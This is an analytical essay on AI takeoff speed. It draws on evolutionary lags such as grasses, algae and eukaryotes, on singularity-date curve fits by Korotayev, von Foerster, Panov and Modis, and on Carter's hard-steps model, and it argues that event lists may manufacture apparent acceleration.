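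Grasses are his main example. They are not a major transition, but their fossil record is unusually good because they make tiny bodies of silica, called phytoliths, that survive in sediment. Grasses evolved and split into their main groups at least 25 million years before grasslands became widespread. Phytoliths from those years show that grasses were present but didn't matter much.

Newer dating suggests that grasses took longer to become dominant. *Where Does Novelty Come From?*, an interview with Erwin in Nautilus, puts the first grasses at 55 million years ago, but the oldest grass fossils reported in *The stepwise rise of angiosperm-dominated terrestrial ecosystems* come from China and are 101 to 113 million years old. By about 50 million years ago, grasses grew almost everywhere but were scarce wherever they grew. In North America, *The origin and evolution of open habitats in North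 America* finds firm evidence of open country only from 23 million years ago. Grasses with C4 photosynthesis, a variant suited to drier conditions, became dominant between 8 and 3 million years ago, according to *The Origins of C4 Grasslands*.

Grasses reached most of the world roughly 50 to 60 million years after the date of their oldest fossils. They helped create open country in North America after about 80 to 90 million years, and C4 grasses became dominant only after 93 to 110 million. All three are fair estimates of how long grasses took to spread, but the first measures how widely they were distributed and the other two measure how much they changed the landscape. The difference matters just as much for a technology that many people have tried but few depend on.

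### Why the delays happen

Sometimes a transition is delayed because the environment can't yet support it. Low oxygen is the usual explanation for why large animals came so late, since active bodies need a lot of it, but it doesn't explain the whole delay. Javaux argues that oxygen did not hold back the origin of eukaryotes, because the ancestor of the mitochondrion could have lived on between 0.001 and 0.4 percent of today's level. For animals, *Vendozoa and selective forces on animal origin and early diversification* treats more oxygen as a condition that allowed them to evolve, not as the cause. On that account, the cause was a new way of filtering food in the single-celled relatives of animals, which supplied the kind of cell from which animals could evolve.

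That is an example of a missing complementary trait, which is probably the most common cause of lags. Early grasses lived mainly in forests. Two large groups later independently evolved ways to cope with dry conditions, and only then could grasses take over open country. A drier climate also helped, and *The rise of grasslands is linked to atmospheric CO2 decline in the late Palaeogene* connects their spread with falling carbon dioxide. Green algae may have needed a particular sterol before they could spread. Hoshino and colleagues find that the ability to make it emerged between 720 and 635 million years ago, shortly before green algae became dominant, and suggest that the sterol helped the algae's membranes withstand large swings in temperature.

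Erwin's example is a genetic switch called a distal enhancer, a stretch of DNA that can lie tens of thousands of DNA letters away from the gene it controls. Complex animals control many of their genes this way, which lets them use one gene in many parts of the body. According to Erwin, sponges and jellyfish have had distal enhancers for 600 million years without using them, while flies and mammals use them all the time. He calls such groundwork "potentiation", and when Nautilus asked whether anyone could identify it before the novelty it enables, he said no. This is a problem for forecasters of either kind, because they can't tell how close a transition is to taking off if nobody knows beforehand which missing piece matters.

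Established competitors can also delay a newcomer's spread. Brocks and colleagues argued in 2017 that cyanobacteria, which need less phosphorus than algae, dominated the ocean until melting glaciers washed in a surge of nutrients. *The effects of marine eukaryote evolution on phosphorus, carbon and oxygen cycling* objects that such a surge would have been temporary, while the change it is supposed to explain was permanent. *Bisnorgammacerane traces predatory pressure and the persistent rise of algal ecosystems after Snowball Earth* accepts that algae needed the nutrients but argues that predators were the decisive factor, because they ate so many cyanobacteria that algae could move in. In both the nutrient and predator accounts, algae could live in the ocean long before they dominated it, and something other than an improvement in the algae allowed them to spread.

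An incumbent can also be another newcomer. Sandin and colleagues suggest that competition with now-extinct lineages slowed the early diversification of modern eukaryotes. In Cyprus Mail's *Molecular fossils open window on lost world of primordial life* (2023), the geochemist Jochen Brocks similarly says that the extinction of the organisms that made the simple sterols opened the way for modern eukaryotes to spread around 800 million years ago. If AI follows this pattern, the first kind of AI to become common might not be the transformative kind.

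*Major Evolutionary Transitions and the Roles of Facilitation and Information* (Robin, Denton and colleagues, 2021) combines these causes into a general account. They point out that the standard list of transitions concerns organisms and ignores what happens to ecosystems. Single-celled eukaryotes count as a major transition, but in their view these cells alone did not change ecosystems significantly. They call the eukaryotic cell a "facilitating" transition, one that is necessary for a later transformation but can't produce it alone. The transformation came in the Cambrian, when eukaryotes also had multicellular bodies, eggs and sperm of different sizes, and hard outer skeletons. Rising oxygen acted as a catalyst.

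The discovery of abundant simple sterols suggests that "failed" is a little strong, and there are signs that some eukaryotes were eating others 1.75 billion years ago. But Robin and colleagues' main point still holds, because bacteria remained the ocean's main producers even when eukaryotes were common and active. On their account, several other innovations did not yet exist for most of the billion-year lag, so the lag does not measure how long one innovation needed to spread.

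### What follows for AI

By Erwin's definitions, AI could be a novelty long before it is an innovation. When *Nautilus* asked him about AI, he said that replacing coders is not truly novel, but that some AI systems seem to do things nobody could do before. He added that he doesn't understand the subject well enough to be sure. Even if these systems are novel, his framework doesn't imply that they will matter by any particular date.

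The slow forecast depends on AI facing obstacles like those that held back algae and grasses. A very capable system may still need robots to do physical work, or laws that let it act without human approval. People and firms already do the jobs it would take over, and they may keep those jobs for a long time even if they are no better at them than AI. The delay need not last millions of years, and how to convert a lag in biology into years for a technology is a separate question.

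*Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* (Bush, 2023), a Scientific American essay by the computational biologist Eliot Bush, makes a related argument from multicellularity. Bush notes that redwoods and whales did not suddenly appear when oxygen levels rose. Trees and mammals need elaborate networks of genes, and ways for cells to stick together and communicate, and these evolved bit by bit. He expects AI to advance incrementally too, by joining things that already exist. His example is a human-owned company in which machines run operations and do research. He thinks the immediate danger lies in hybrids like this, because the humans in them would supply the desire to dominate.

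The eukaryotic cell supports Bush's point about hybrids, since it began as a merger. But his argument is more about the path AI will take than how long it will take. A company could hand over its operations one department at a time and still finish within two years. Bush doesn't seem to expect a comfortable delay either, since he warns that people may need to act quickly. His reason is that the animals that survived the Cambrian shaped everything that came after, and the early days of AI might matter as much.

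Robin and colleagues also suggest that humans may be a facilitating transition. Algorithms now produce information that people can't reproduce or fully understand, and they speculate that this could lead living and non-living systems to merge. In that case, the time already spent building computers, power grids and written records would be part of the preparation. AI might arrive with many of its complementary traits in place, more like a drought-tolerant grass in a drying climate than the first grass in a forest.

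### Long lags with fast endings

The same record contains a serious objection to the slow forecast, because change could be fast by geological standards once the obstacles were gone. In the 2017 chronology, algae rose within 14 million years, and in the revised one they became dominant within about 15 million. Either span is a little over 1 percent of the 1.1 billion years between the oldest eukaryote fossils and the rise of algae. The main burst of new animal groups in the Cambrian took perhaps 20 million years, after multicellular eukaryotes had existed for more than a billion.

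Some transitions may have had hardly any lag. Robin and colleagues think the first cells created the first ecosystem, so on their account the transition and the transformation happened together. They also think DNA may have spread quickly once cells began storing information in it, because it is much more stable than RNA. Nobody can check either case against fossils, but both are reminders that eukaryotes are the best example for the slow forecast, not a typical one. The choice of examples can also make transitions look too fast, because a list of completed lags leaves out novelties that have not yet spread. *Approaches to Macroevolution* notes that some striking new features, such as those of flamingos and anteaters, never led to many species.

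How fast the transitions seem to end also depends partly on what is measured. Sandin and colleagues find that most groups of eukaryotes diversified slowly and steadily through the same period in which the chemical record shows algae taking over quickly. Species can accumulate gradually while one group's share of the ocean's food production jumps, just as smooth progress in AI could still bring a sudden jump in economic output. Sandin and colleagues' method works backwards from living species, which makes sudden mass extinctions hard to detect, so the real history may have been less smooth than their curves.

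A long lag can therefore end in a rapid rise. Takeoff speed depends on whether the main obstacles are gone before AI reaches roughly human level. If they are, most of the lag will already be over by then. Otherwise, people could live alongside very capable systems for years before the world changes much.

It would be hard to tell from the rate of spread so far which of these situations we were in. In North America, open country expanded slowly and steadily from 23 million to about 5 million years ago. The expansion then accelerated and was fastest between 3 and 2 million years ago, as the climate cooled and the ice ages began. Someone who measured the trend 6 million years ago would have had 17 million years of evidence that grasslands spread slowly.

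## The reading on which the acceleration is about to end

Korotayev accepts that the intervals between evolutionary transitions have shrunk for four billion years and that they fit a hyperbola ending in 2027 or 2029. But he thinks the end of the curve marks a turning point, after which change will slow down. Grasslands followed the opposite pattern, spreading steadily for millions of years and then speeding up.

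He starts from the fact that no real process can change infinitely fast, so the old pattern has to break before the singularity date. In *On the Next Stage of Earth's Macroevolution*, Krupkin (2026) likewise argues that a singularity in any model shows only where that model stops applying, and that it should prompt people to look for factors that were previously too small to matter.

This is hard to dispute, but it doesn't settle when the break comes. On the curve for the Modis–Kurzweil list, transitions came about every 27 years in 1973 and would come twice a year in 2028. A break at either date is mathematically possible, but by 2028 transitions would be more than fifty times as frequent as in 1973. Korotayev therefore needs evidence that the break comes early, and his main evidence is world population.

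### World population as the model case

In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a paper called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They fitted a curve to estimates of world population from AD 1 to 1958. In the rounded form that Korotayev uses, it is

N = 215,000 / (2027 − t)

where N is the population in millions and t is the year. The idea behind it, as Hart (2026) explains in *News just in*, was that people can think and bacteria can't, so human numbers can grow faster than exponentially.

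The exact day was a joke, as 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen points this out in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), and adds that von Foerster's paper gives an error margin of five and a half years either way. Von Foerster also didn't expect an infinite population. According to *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026), he thought that social, biological or ecological limits would act as a "people-stat", as a thermostat limits temperature.

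The table compares the curve with rounded United Nations estimates. The curve's annual growth rate is 1 divided by the number of years left.

| Year | Population on the curve | Actual population | Growth rate on the curve | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.8 billion | 3.7 billion | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| 1985 | 5.1 billion | 4.9 billion | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 8.0 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% | 1.3% |
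| 2015 | 17.9 billion | 7.5 billion | 8.3% | 1.2% |
| 2026 | 215 billion | 8.3 billion | 100% | 0.8% |

Von Foerster's error margin runs until 2032, but population has already left his curve: it would have to grow about 26-fold to reach the curve's value for the start of 2026. Korotayev dates the break to the early 1970s, about half a century before the singularity date. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* draws the same parallel between population and evolutionary change, but places the break in the mid-1960s.

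Korotayev has reason to think that transitions stopped following their accelerating curve at about the same time as population did. Fomin found that population grows about 2.7-fold between one transition and the next. From this, Korotayev shows that while population grows hyperbolically, the rate of transitions is proportional to the number of people, so the two should rise and slow together.

These two relationships are equivalent while population follows the hyperbola, but they predict different things once it doesn't. If the rate of transitions is proportional to population, 8.3 billion people should produce one about every 14 years, and the pace should hold steady until population falls. If each transition instead needs 2.7 times as many people as the last, the first one after 1950 was due around 2007, when population reached 6.7 billion. The next would need about 18 billion people, far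 more than the United Nations expects there ever to be. So now that population has left the hyperbola, transitions could continue at a steady rate or nearly stop. A steady rate fits better with the idea that more people means more inventors, and it would end the acceleration without the slowdown that Korotayev predicts.

He also points to world output, which stopped following its own, steeper hyperbola around 1973, and to several studies that find slower economic and technological growth in recent decades. He quotes the physicist David LePoire, who blames costlier energy, fewer fundamental discoveries in physics and the need to spend more on the environment. These are reasonable signs of an economic slowdown, but they are only indirect evidence about transitions, since the last interval in both Panov's and Modis's original lists is still the shortest or close to it.

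Korotayev has kept to this reading in his later work. In *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (Korotayev, 2023), he repeats that the slowdown has already begun, and he republished the full analysis as *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (Korotayev, 2025). The 2023 paper adds a second series, running from the Big Bang to the present generation of stars, in which each phase is longer than the one before. The rate of change in this series is about 0.55 divided by the time since the Big Bang, a formula that fits the data with an R² of 0.999996.

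That fit is less remarkable than it looks. If a phase lasts much longer than everything before it, its length is nearly the age of the universe when it ends, and its midpoint is about half that, so one divided by its length must be about 0.5 divided by its midpoint. The series shows that change in the cosmos slowed after a fast start, but it gives no reason to expect the same on Earth after 2027.

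### Modis's S-curve

Modis also expects a slowdown. He thinks natural growth follows an S-curve, on which the growth rate is proportional both to what has been achieved and to what remains before a ceiling. The curve looks exponential early on, when the ceiling is far away. Growth is fastest halfway up and then slows.

To apply this to history, he assumes that every milestone on his list is equally important, and defines importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one. A milestone that comes 50 years before the next one therefore brings twice as much change as one that comes 100 years before. If total change follows an S-curve, the change per milestone should rise to a peak and then fall, so the intervals between milestones should shrink and then lengthen.

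*Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) compares the S-curve with an exponential version, in which change grows by a constant factor at each milestone. Because that factor applies per milestone rather than per year, the exponential version has a singularity date, as Panov's formula does. It put the next milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with infinite change by about 2023. The S-curve put the next two in 2033 and 2078. Modis admitted that the S-curve fitted the past only slightly better, so the forecasts were the real test.

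Eight years later, in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2020), he noted that three of the milestones predicted by the exponential trend were due and none had appeared. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) counts AI as a milestone comparable to the internet, dates it to 2023 and acknowledges that it came ten years earlier than the S-curve had predicted. After refitting the curve to human history alone, he expects the next milestone in 2050–2052 and the following one in 2085–2092.

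By Modis's count, the S-curve did much better than the exponential. One milestone has appeared since the internet, whereas the exponential predicted five by 2021. But his dates don't yet show a slowdown. The last three intervals in the 2025 list are about 46, 46 and 28 years, so the latest is the shortest. Longer intervals appear only in the curve's forecast. Modis has also become more cautious. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026), he says that complexity "may be at a historical peak" and leaves open whether the acceleration will continue, level off or reverse.

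The S-curve is not a forecast of a slow AI takeoff either. Modis places AI at the very top of the curve and expects its impact to exceed the internet's. He expects a longer wait for whatever comes after AI. Someone could accept all of this and still think AI will transform the world within a few years.

His record with S-curves is mixed. From data up to 1988, he correctly forecast that AIDS would level off at a little over 2 percent of American deaths by the mid-1990s. He did much worse with the internet. In 2012 he thought American use had reached its ceiling at 72 percent of the population, and that use outside the United States and the European Union would stall at 33 percent for some time. About three-quarters of all people are now online. The early part of an S-curve often gives little idea of where it will level off.

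### The dates that have passed

Korotayev traces the practice of calculating singularity dates to the historian Henry Adams in 1909, and also mentions Rein Taagepera, who worked on world output, and Sergey Grinchenko, who worked on stages of evolution. Grinchenko, like Korotayev, thinks his date marks the start of a slowdown.

| Calculation | Series | Singularity date |
|---|---|---|
| Adams, 1909 | Human history | 1921 or 2025, by two methods |
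| Von Foerster and colleagues, 1960 | World population | November 2026, ± 5.5 years |
| Taagepera, 1976 | World output | 2005 |
| Grinchenko, 2001 | Stages of evolution | 1981 |
| Panov, 2005 | Biospheric revolutions | 2004, ± 15 years |
| Modis, 2012, exponential version | Milestones since the Big Bang | About 2023 |
| Korotayev, 2018 | Panov's list | 2027 |
| Korotayev, 2018 | Modis–Kurzweil list | 2029 |

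Only the last two dates are still in the future, but both curves already imply frequent global transitions. If 2027 means the start of that year, Korotayev's curve for Panov's list implies one every two or three weeks in early December 2026. The curve for the Modis–Kurzweil list implies about one a year by the end of 2026. Starting from the internet in 1995, it puts the next four transitions in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and the second half of 2026.

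By the standard that Modis applied to the past, AI is one milestone so far, not four. One could match AI events to most of these dates. In 2012 a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the deep-learning boom. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and models trained to reason at length followed in 2024. But if each of these counts as a transition, then railways, the telegraph and electric light should probably count separately too, and the lists allow only one or two entries for the whole nineteenth century. Adding them would shorten the earlier intervals, and the dates would no longer fit the curve.

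The next stage need not be AI. Krupkin's criteria for a new stage include areas that exclude outsiders and a stream of things outsiders can't understand. He concludes that the best candidate is a bloc of closely coordinated states, and he leaves the role of language models for later work. Researchers who start from the same equation already disagree widely about what the next transition is, so it will be hard for them to agree on whether it has happened.

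Economic data are less open to interpretation. In *Artificial intelligence and the problem of singularity in economics*, Kapeliushnikov (2025) argues that explosive growth won't come soon, because if it were near, some key economic figures would already be behaving unusually. This is good evidence that the world economy isn't following a hyperbola towards 2029, but weaker evidence against a jump, because fast-growing AI may still be too small a part of the economy to show up in the total.

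Modis's method offers a way to tell the two apart, but it is slow, because he can't calculate how much change AI has brought until the next milestone arrives. If that happens around 2051, AI will fit his curve. If something of equal importance arrives in 2030, AI's score will be about four times his forecast, and it will be hard to argue that the acceleration had peaked.

### Whether a new acceleration could start

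People who expect a fast takeoff can accept that the old curve no longer holds and still expect any slowdown to be short. Modis himself writes that "a new S-curve begins where the previous one left off", usually after a major innovation makes room for more growth. Kurzweil thinks this can go on indefinitely. Modis replies that a series of S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which also levels off.

That may well be true, but the larger ceiling could be very far away. Modis's S-curve for twentieth-century population levels off at around nine or ten billion. When he fits an S-curve to all the data since AD 1, the ceiling is 1.75 trillion, give or take 75 percent, which population would reach around 2700. He doesn't treat this as a serious forecast, but it shows that we can infer little about the next few decades from the existence of a ceiling.

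Malkov (2020), in *About the Singularity in Biological and Social Evolution*, describes a cycle that is compatible with both views. A revolutionary innovation opens new possibilities, and strong feedback produces hyperbolic growth until something holds it back. Slow development follows for a long time, until another breakthrough restarts the cycle. On this account, the singularity date marks the end of one transition. Korotayev could be right that the current curve is ending, and AI could still start the next one. But Malkov's cycle has a slow period between the two, so a fast takeoff would require that this period be skipped or that it began in the 1970s.

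The best reply from those who expect a fast takeoff is that population left its growth curve for a reason that need not apply to machines. According to Modis, the main reason was that rising living standards gave people things they would rather do than have children. The world didn't run out of food or room. Greater wealth stopped leading to more people, and that broke the loop. A company that earns more from AI, however, can buy more chips and run more copies of it. If AI systems can do research, the old loop could start again with computing power in place of population.

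Some of the reasons for a slowdown would still apply. AI systems need energy, and if fundamental discoveries are getting harder to make, they are getting harder for machines too. Researchers, human or AI, can compensate for this only if their numbers or abilities grow quickly enough.

Korotayev now seems to take the possibility of a new beginning seriously. Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev (2025), in *Мир стоит на пороге эпохи технологической сингулярности* ("The world is on the threshold of the era of technological singularity"), put the probability of human-level AI by 2027–2029 close to one because those years coincide with the dates of the evolutionary singularity. They expect 15 to 20 years in which human evolution could take different paths, and they think a close partnership between people and AI would lead to the better one.

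This is hard to reconcile with his earlier view that there was no reason to expect an extraordinary acceleration around 2029. Both can be true if human-level AI arrives on time but doesn't speed up technological progress much, or if the old acceleration ends just as a new one begins. Either way, the matching dates are weak evidence for such a high probability. Korotayev warned in 2018 against taking the agreement between his singularity dates too seriously, because much of it was due to chance.

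## Whether the intervals really shrink

Korotayev and the people who expect an abrupt change disagree about what comes next, but both assume that the intervals between transitions have been shrinking for four billion years. Most of the evidence for this is lists of events that people chose.

### How a list can produce its own curve

In Panov's formula, the time left until the singularity date shrinks by a constant factor at each event. Any list of events spread evenly in logarithmic time will fit this formula, with about as many events between a billion and 100 million years ago as between 1,000 and 100 years ago. Someone who picks events this way will get a straight line on Panov's plot, whatever really happened.

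Suppose nothing ever accelerated, and events of equal importance happened once every ten years for four billion years, for a total of 400 million. A person could still pick 19 that fit Panov's formula almost perfectly by taking two or three from each tenfold stretch of time.

Panov's own list starts four billion years before 2004 and ends 54 years before it, so the time left shrinks by a factor of about 74 million over the whole series. Nineteen events make 18 gaps. If the events lay perfectly evenly in logarithmic time, the factor per event would be

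(4,000,000,000 / 54)^(1/18) ≈ 2.74

Panov's fit to all 19 dates gave 2.67 ± 0.15. The first and last dates and the number of events are therefore enough to get his result. Measuring from Korotayev's date of 2027 instead of 2004 changes the answer only to 2.68. Ten events between the same endpoints would give a factor of about 7.5, and 37 would give about 1.65, so the factor mostly reflects how many events Panov listed.

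The table counts the events on both lists, using midpoints where Panov gives a range.

| Years before 2000 | Panov's events | Modis's events |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion to 10 billion | 2 | 4 |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 2 | 3 |
| 10 million to 100 million | 2 | 3 |
| 1 million to 10 million | 2 | 2 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 3 | 4 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 2 | 3 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 3 | 3 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 2 | 3 |
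| 10 to 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 to 10 | 0 | 1 |

The acceleration may still be real, since a perfect list of transitions that followed a hyperbola would also produce a straight line. But the line would appear even if the acceleration were an illusion, so its value as evidence depends on how the compilers chose their events.

Panov admits he had no exact method. He identified revolutions by signs that Nazaretyan had proposed, and for human history he followed the periods used by the historian Igor Diakonov and the physicist Sergey Kapitza. Both had already concluded that history accelerates. Diakonov wrote in 1994 that the pattern implied a singularity in the near future, and Kapitza proposed in 1996 that human development speeds up by a factor of 2.5 to 3. Panov treats the similarity between his factor of 2.67 and Kapitza's as confirmation, but the human part of his list may just reproduce a number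 that was already in his source.

Many of the older entries have a similar problem. Five of them mark the start of a named geological era or period, such as the Mesozoic or the Quaternary. Geologists divide recent time more finely, partly because younger rocks preserve more. Historians do the same with recent centuries, which left more documents and perhaps interest them more.

### Two lists with no common source

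Korotayev replies that Modis and Panov worked independently and still arrived at almost the same equation. Modis used only Western works in English, while 18 of Panov's 30 references were Russian works in Russian.

This is good evidence that neither man copied the other. But two lists can give the same equation for a simpler reason. Suppose an event happens x years before the singularity date, and the next happens x/r years before it. The gap between them is x(1 − 1/r), so the rate of events is

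rate = C/x, where C = r/(r − 1)

This is Korotayev's hyperbola, and it follows from even spacing in logarithmic time alone. Korotayev was struck most by how close the exponent of x was to 1 for both lists (1.003 for Modis's and 1.01 for Panov's), more than by the two singularity dates being only two years apart. The exponent is always exactly 1 for lists that are evenly spaced in logarithmic time.

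The constant C doesn't vary much either. Listing two events per factor of ten gives a C of about 1.5, listing three gives 1.9, and listing four gives 2.3. Korotayev got about 1.9 for Panov's list and 2.1 for Modis's.

By the same equation, the time from the start of the last gap to the singularity is C times the length of that gap. Korotayev used a later version of Panov's list that ends with the collapse of the Communist bloc, and he dated its last gap from 1950 to 1991. Multiplying those 41 years by 1.886, his exact value of C, gives 77 years, which puts the singularity in 2027. The last gap on Modis's list also starts in 1950 and lasts about 45 years, which gives 2042 by this shortcut, compared with 2029 from the full fit. Any similar list that ends with a gap of around 40 years will give a date in the first half of this century.

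Modis and Panov mostly list different events, though their events should also match if both had found a real sequence of transitions. Korotayev finds only one entry with the same name and date, the origin of life four billion years ago. One other date, 1950, appears on both lists under different names. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis lists ten events and Panov seven. Modis includes the first flowering plants and the first orangutan, which Panov omits. Both include fire, but Panov dates it to 700,000 years ago and Modis to 325,000.

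The lists agree exactly near their ends and differ in between, yet they produce the same curve. That would be odd if the curve described the events, but expected if it came from the spacing. Modis also started with expectations. He recalls that in about 1995, some seven years before he published his list, he thought he was the first person to discover the pattern.

### The same chart drawn at other dates

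The biologist PZ Myers objected to Kurzweil's use of mammals, primates and humans as milestones in his charts, because the ancestry of cows has similar divisions. Cows and people had the same ancestors for most of life's four billion years, and the cow's line kept branching after they split. A history of life written for cows would include the first ruminants and the first cattle, so its events would also cluster near the present. Myers's objection applies to the charts' biological milestones but not to farming, writing or printing.

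In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that such a chart always puts the singularity near the date the chart is drawn. Its time axis shows years before the present on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line towards shorter and shorter gaps always leads to the present. Kelly imagines Benjamin Franklin drawing the chart in 1800 and concluding that the singularity was about to happen.

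This claim is too strong if the events are fixed in advance. If Panov's list stopped in 1830, its last gap would be 330 years. If each later gap were 2.67 times shorter than the one before, the later gaps would add up to 198 years and end in 2028. A list that stopped in 1500 would point to about 2100, so someone using it then would have expected a wait of six centuries. A list that stopped in AD 500 would give a much worse answer, around 1250.

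But nobody in 1800 would have written Panov's list, which has no events between 1500 and 1830. They would surely have included the Reformation, Newton's physics or the French Revolution. Extra recent events shorten the last gaps and move the predicted singularity closer to the compiler's own time. Kelly is therefore right about how people choose events, even though the date predicted from a fixed list need not change with the observer's own date.

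Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) describes a simpler test by the journalist Kevin Drum. One of Kurzweil's charts stopped about 30 years before the book came out. Drum extended the line to 2005 and found that major inventions should have been arriving about a week apart by then.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called this extension "utterly invalid", because an axis showing the logarithm of time before the present can't be extended into the future. He said that the charts show only that change has accelerated in the past. For forecasts he relies on measured quantities, such as how much computing a given sum of money buys, plotted against ordinary calendar time. This is a reasonable answer to Drum, but it rules out using event lists as forecasts. It also doesn't defend the claim that change accelerated in the past, which the choice of events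 makes doubtful.

*Global Society as Singularity and Point of Transition to the New Phase* (Dobrolyubov, 2019) likewise accepts curves fitted to a single measured quantity, such as population or the number of transistors on a chip. It rejects curves that treat the Cambrian explosion, the first cities and electricity as events of one kind. Dobrolyubov's own list has only changes in the structure of human societies since the start of farming. He spaces them evenly, 1,893 years apart, and puts the last, a single global society, in AD 3930. Over the same stretch of history, Panov's intervals fall from 5,000 years to 120.

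Dobrolyubov chose his events to suit a theory about how societies grow, so his list is no better evidence for a steady pace than Panov's is for acceleration. Still, the two found opposite patterns in the same 12,000 years, which suggests that the pattern depends on which events are chosen.

### Counting only biological transitions

Using a list made for another purpose reduces the freedom of choice. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry were not trying to show that evolution accelerates, and their transitions all meet some version of one definition.

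The best-known counterexample to the pattern of shrinking intervals is the biological sequence from Gillings and colleagues, with intervals of 1, 2 and 0.5 billion years. But that sequence depends on a doubtful date for the origin of eukaryotes, a billion years before their oldest uncontested fossils. If eukaryotes began 1.75 billion years ago instead, the intervals are roughly 2, 1.2 and 0.6 billion years, each shorter than the last.

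The next table shows the same test on several versions of Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's list. It dates the first cells to 3.8 billion years ago, eukaryotes to 1.75, plastids to about 1.5, sex to 1.2, animals to 0.6 and insect colonies to roughly 0.15. Language is so recent that its date rounds to zero. The transitions before the first cells are too old to date separately.

| Transitions counted | Successive intervals (billions of years) |
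|---|---|
| First cells, eukaryotes, animals, language | 2.05, 1.15, 0.6 |
| 1995 list: first cells, eukaryotes, sex, animals, colonies, language | 2.05, 0.55, 0.6, 0.45, 0.15 |
| 2015 list: first cells, eukaryotes, plastids, animals, colonies, language | 2.05, 0.25, 0.9, 0.45, 0.15 |
| 2015 list with the oldest multicellular fossils (1.63 billion years ago) in place of animals | 2.05, 0.12, 0.13, 1.35, 0.15 |

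The first interval is the longest in every row, which is some sign of acceleration. Only in the first row do the intervals shrink at every step, and even that would no longer hold if eukaryotes began with the mitochondrion 2.2 billion years ago, because the first two intervals would then both be 1.6 billion years. The intervals in the 1995 list come close to shrinking steadily, but moving the date for sex or animals by 50 million years would change the order of the middle ones, and nobody can date either that precisely.

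Even where the intervals shrink, they shrink far less than on Panov's list. In the 1995 row, the last interval is about a fourteenth of the first, while on Panov's list it is about a twenty-millionth. Almost all of the difference comes from the 16 events he places after the Cambrian explosion. Of these, only the spread of art and advanced hunting tools 40,000 years ago might roughly correspond to a transition on Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's list, the origin of language.

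The case for a steep acceleration therefore rests on human history, where a single quantity, world population, shows it without a list of events. Population grew at an increasing rate for thousands of years before the early 1970s. But if the acceleration comes from people and their inventions, it is much younger than four billion years, and a forecaster can't cite the whole history of life as evidence that it will continue.

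### Why hard steps end up evenly spaced

The physicist Brandon Carter's hard-steps model gives a reason to doubt that a long interval is even a sign that evolution was slow. A hard step is an evolutionary event so unlikely that its expected waiting time is longer than the time available.

Carter was trying to explain a coincidence. Intelligent life took several billion years to appear on Earth, and the Sun will keep the planet habitable for several billion years, although nothing obvious connects the two periods. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, people should find themselves on a much younger planet. He concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star keeps a planet habitable, so it hardly ever appears. Where it does, it must appear while the planet is still habitable, and probably after much of that period has passed.

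Suppose there are n hard steps, which must happen in order within T years. Each has a constant chance λ of happening per year once the previous step is complete. The probability that the wait for a step lasts t years is proportional to

λe^(−λt) ≈ λ

The approximation works because λt stays very small throughout the available time, so a wait of 100 million years is about as likely as a wait of two billion years if there is time for both.

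The same is true of every hard step, so the probability of a particular set of waits is proportional to λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ, however long each wait is, as long as they add up to less than T. Every way of dividing up the T years is equally likely. There are n + 1 pieces to divide them into, the n waits and the time left over at the end. No piece tends to be longer than any other, and together they make up T, so the average length of each is

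T / (n + 1)

The result doesn't depend on the values of λ. Making one step a thousand times harder makes success a thousand times less likely, but when success does happen, the harder step takes no longer on average than the others.

Hanson, who developed the model further, illustrates this with five locks that someone has to pick within an hour. On average, the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the rare cases where all five are opened in time, the two easiest take about as long as usual. The 10-hour and 100-hour locks take an average of 0.24 hours each, and an average of 0.24 hours is left at the end. Someone who saw only the successes could not tell from these averages that one lock was ten times harder than the other.

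Because no wait tends to be longer than another, every order of lengths is equally likely too. Any k waits can come in k! orders (k × (k − 1) × … × 1), and in only one of these is each wait shorter than the last. The chance that k gaps between hard steps shrink every time is therefore

1 / k!

In a fair sample of hard steps, the chance that each gap is shorter than the one before is 1 in 6 for three gaps, 1 in 24 for four and 1 in 120 for five. For Panov's 18 gaps it is about 1 in 6 quadrillion, so his events can't be a fair sample of hard steps. Either something really accelerated or the choice of events produced the pattern.

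The three shrinking intervals in the first row of the biological table are much less impressive. If these transitions were hard steps, three intervals would shrink in this way by chance one time in six. The run also leaves out the wait for life to appear. If the oceans formed 4.2 billion years ago, that wait was about 0.4 billion years, and the series becomes 0.4, 2.05, 1.15 and 0.6 billion years.

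### How well the model fits the dates

Carter's *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) assumes that the Earth will be habitable for about six billion years, of which about five have passed. On average, the last of n steps should come after n/(n + 1) of the time available, which points to about five steps. Carter prefers six if life began on Mars. His six are the origin of life, cyanobacteria, eukaryotes, sex, large animals and humans. With six steps, the expected gap is about 0.86 billion years. The dated steps on his list are about 0.8 billion years apart on average, with individual gaps from 0.6 to 1.3 billion.

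This success is weaker than it looks, because Carter also had some freedom in choosing his steps. He considers matching the four great eons of geological time to four hard steps, but finds the eons too unequal in length. Two are about twice as long as the others, so he assigns two steps to each of the longer eons, for a total of six. The expected pattern may have influenced his list as well as Panov's, although Carter's steps are evenly spaced in ordinary time and Panov's events in logarithmic time.

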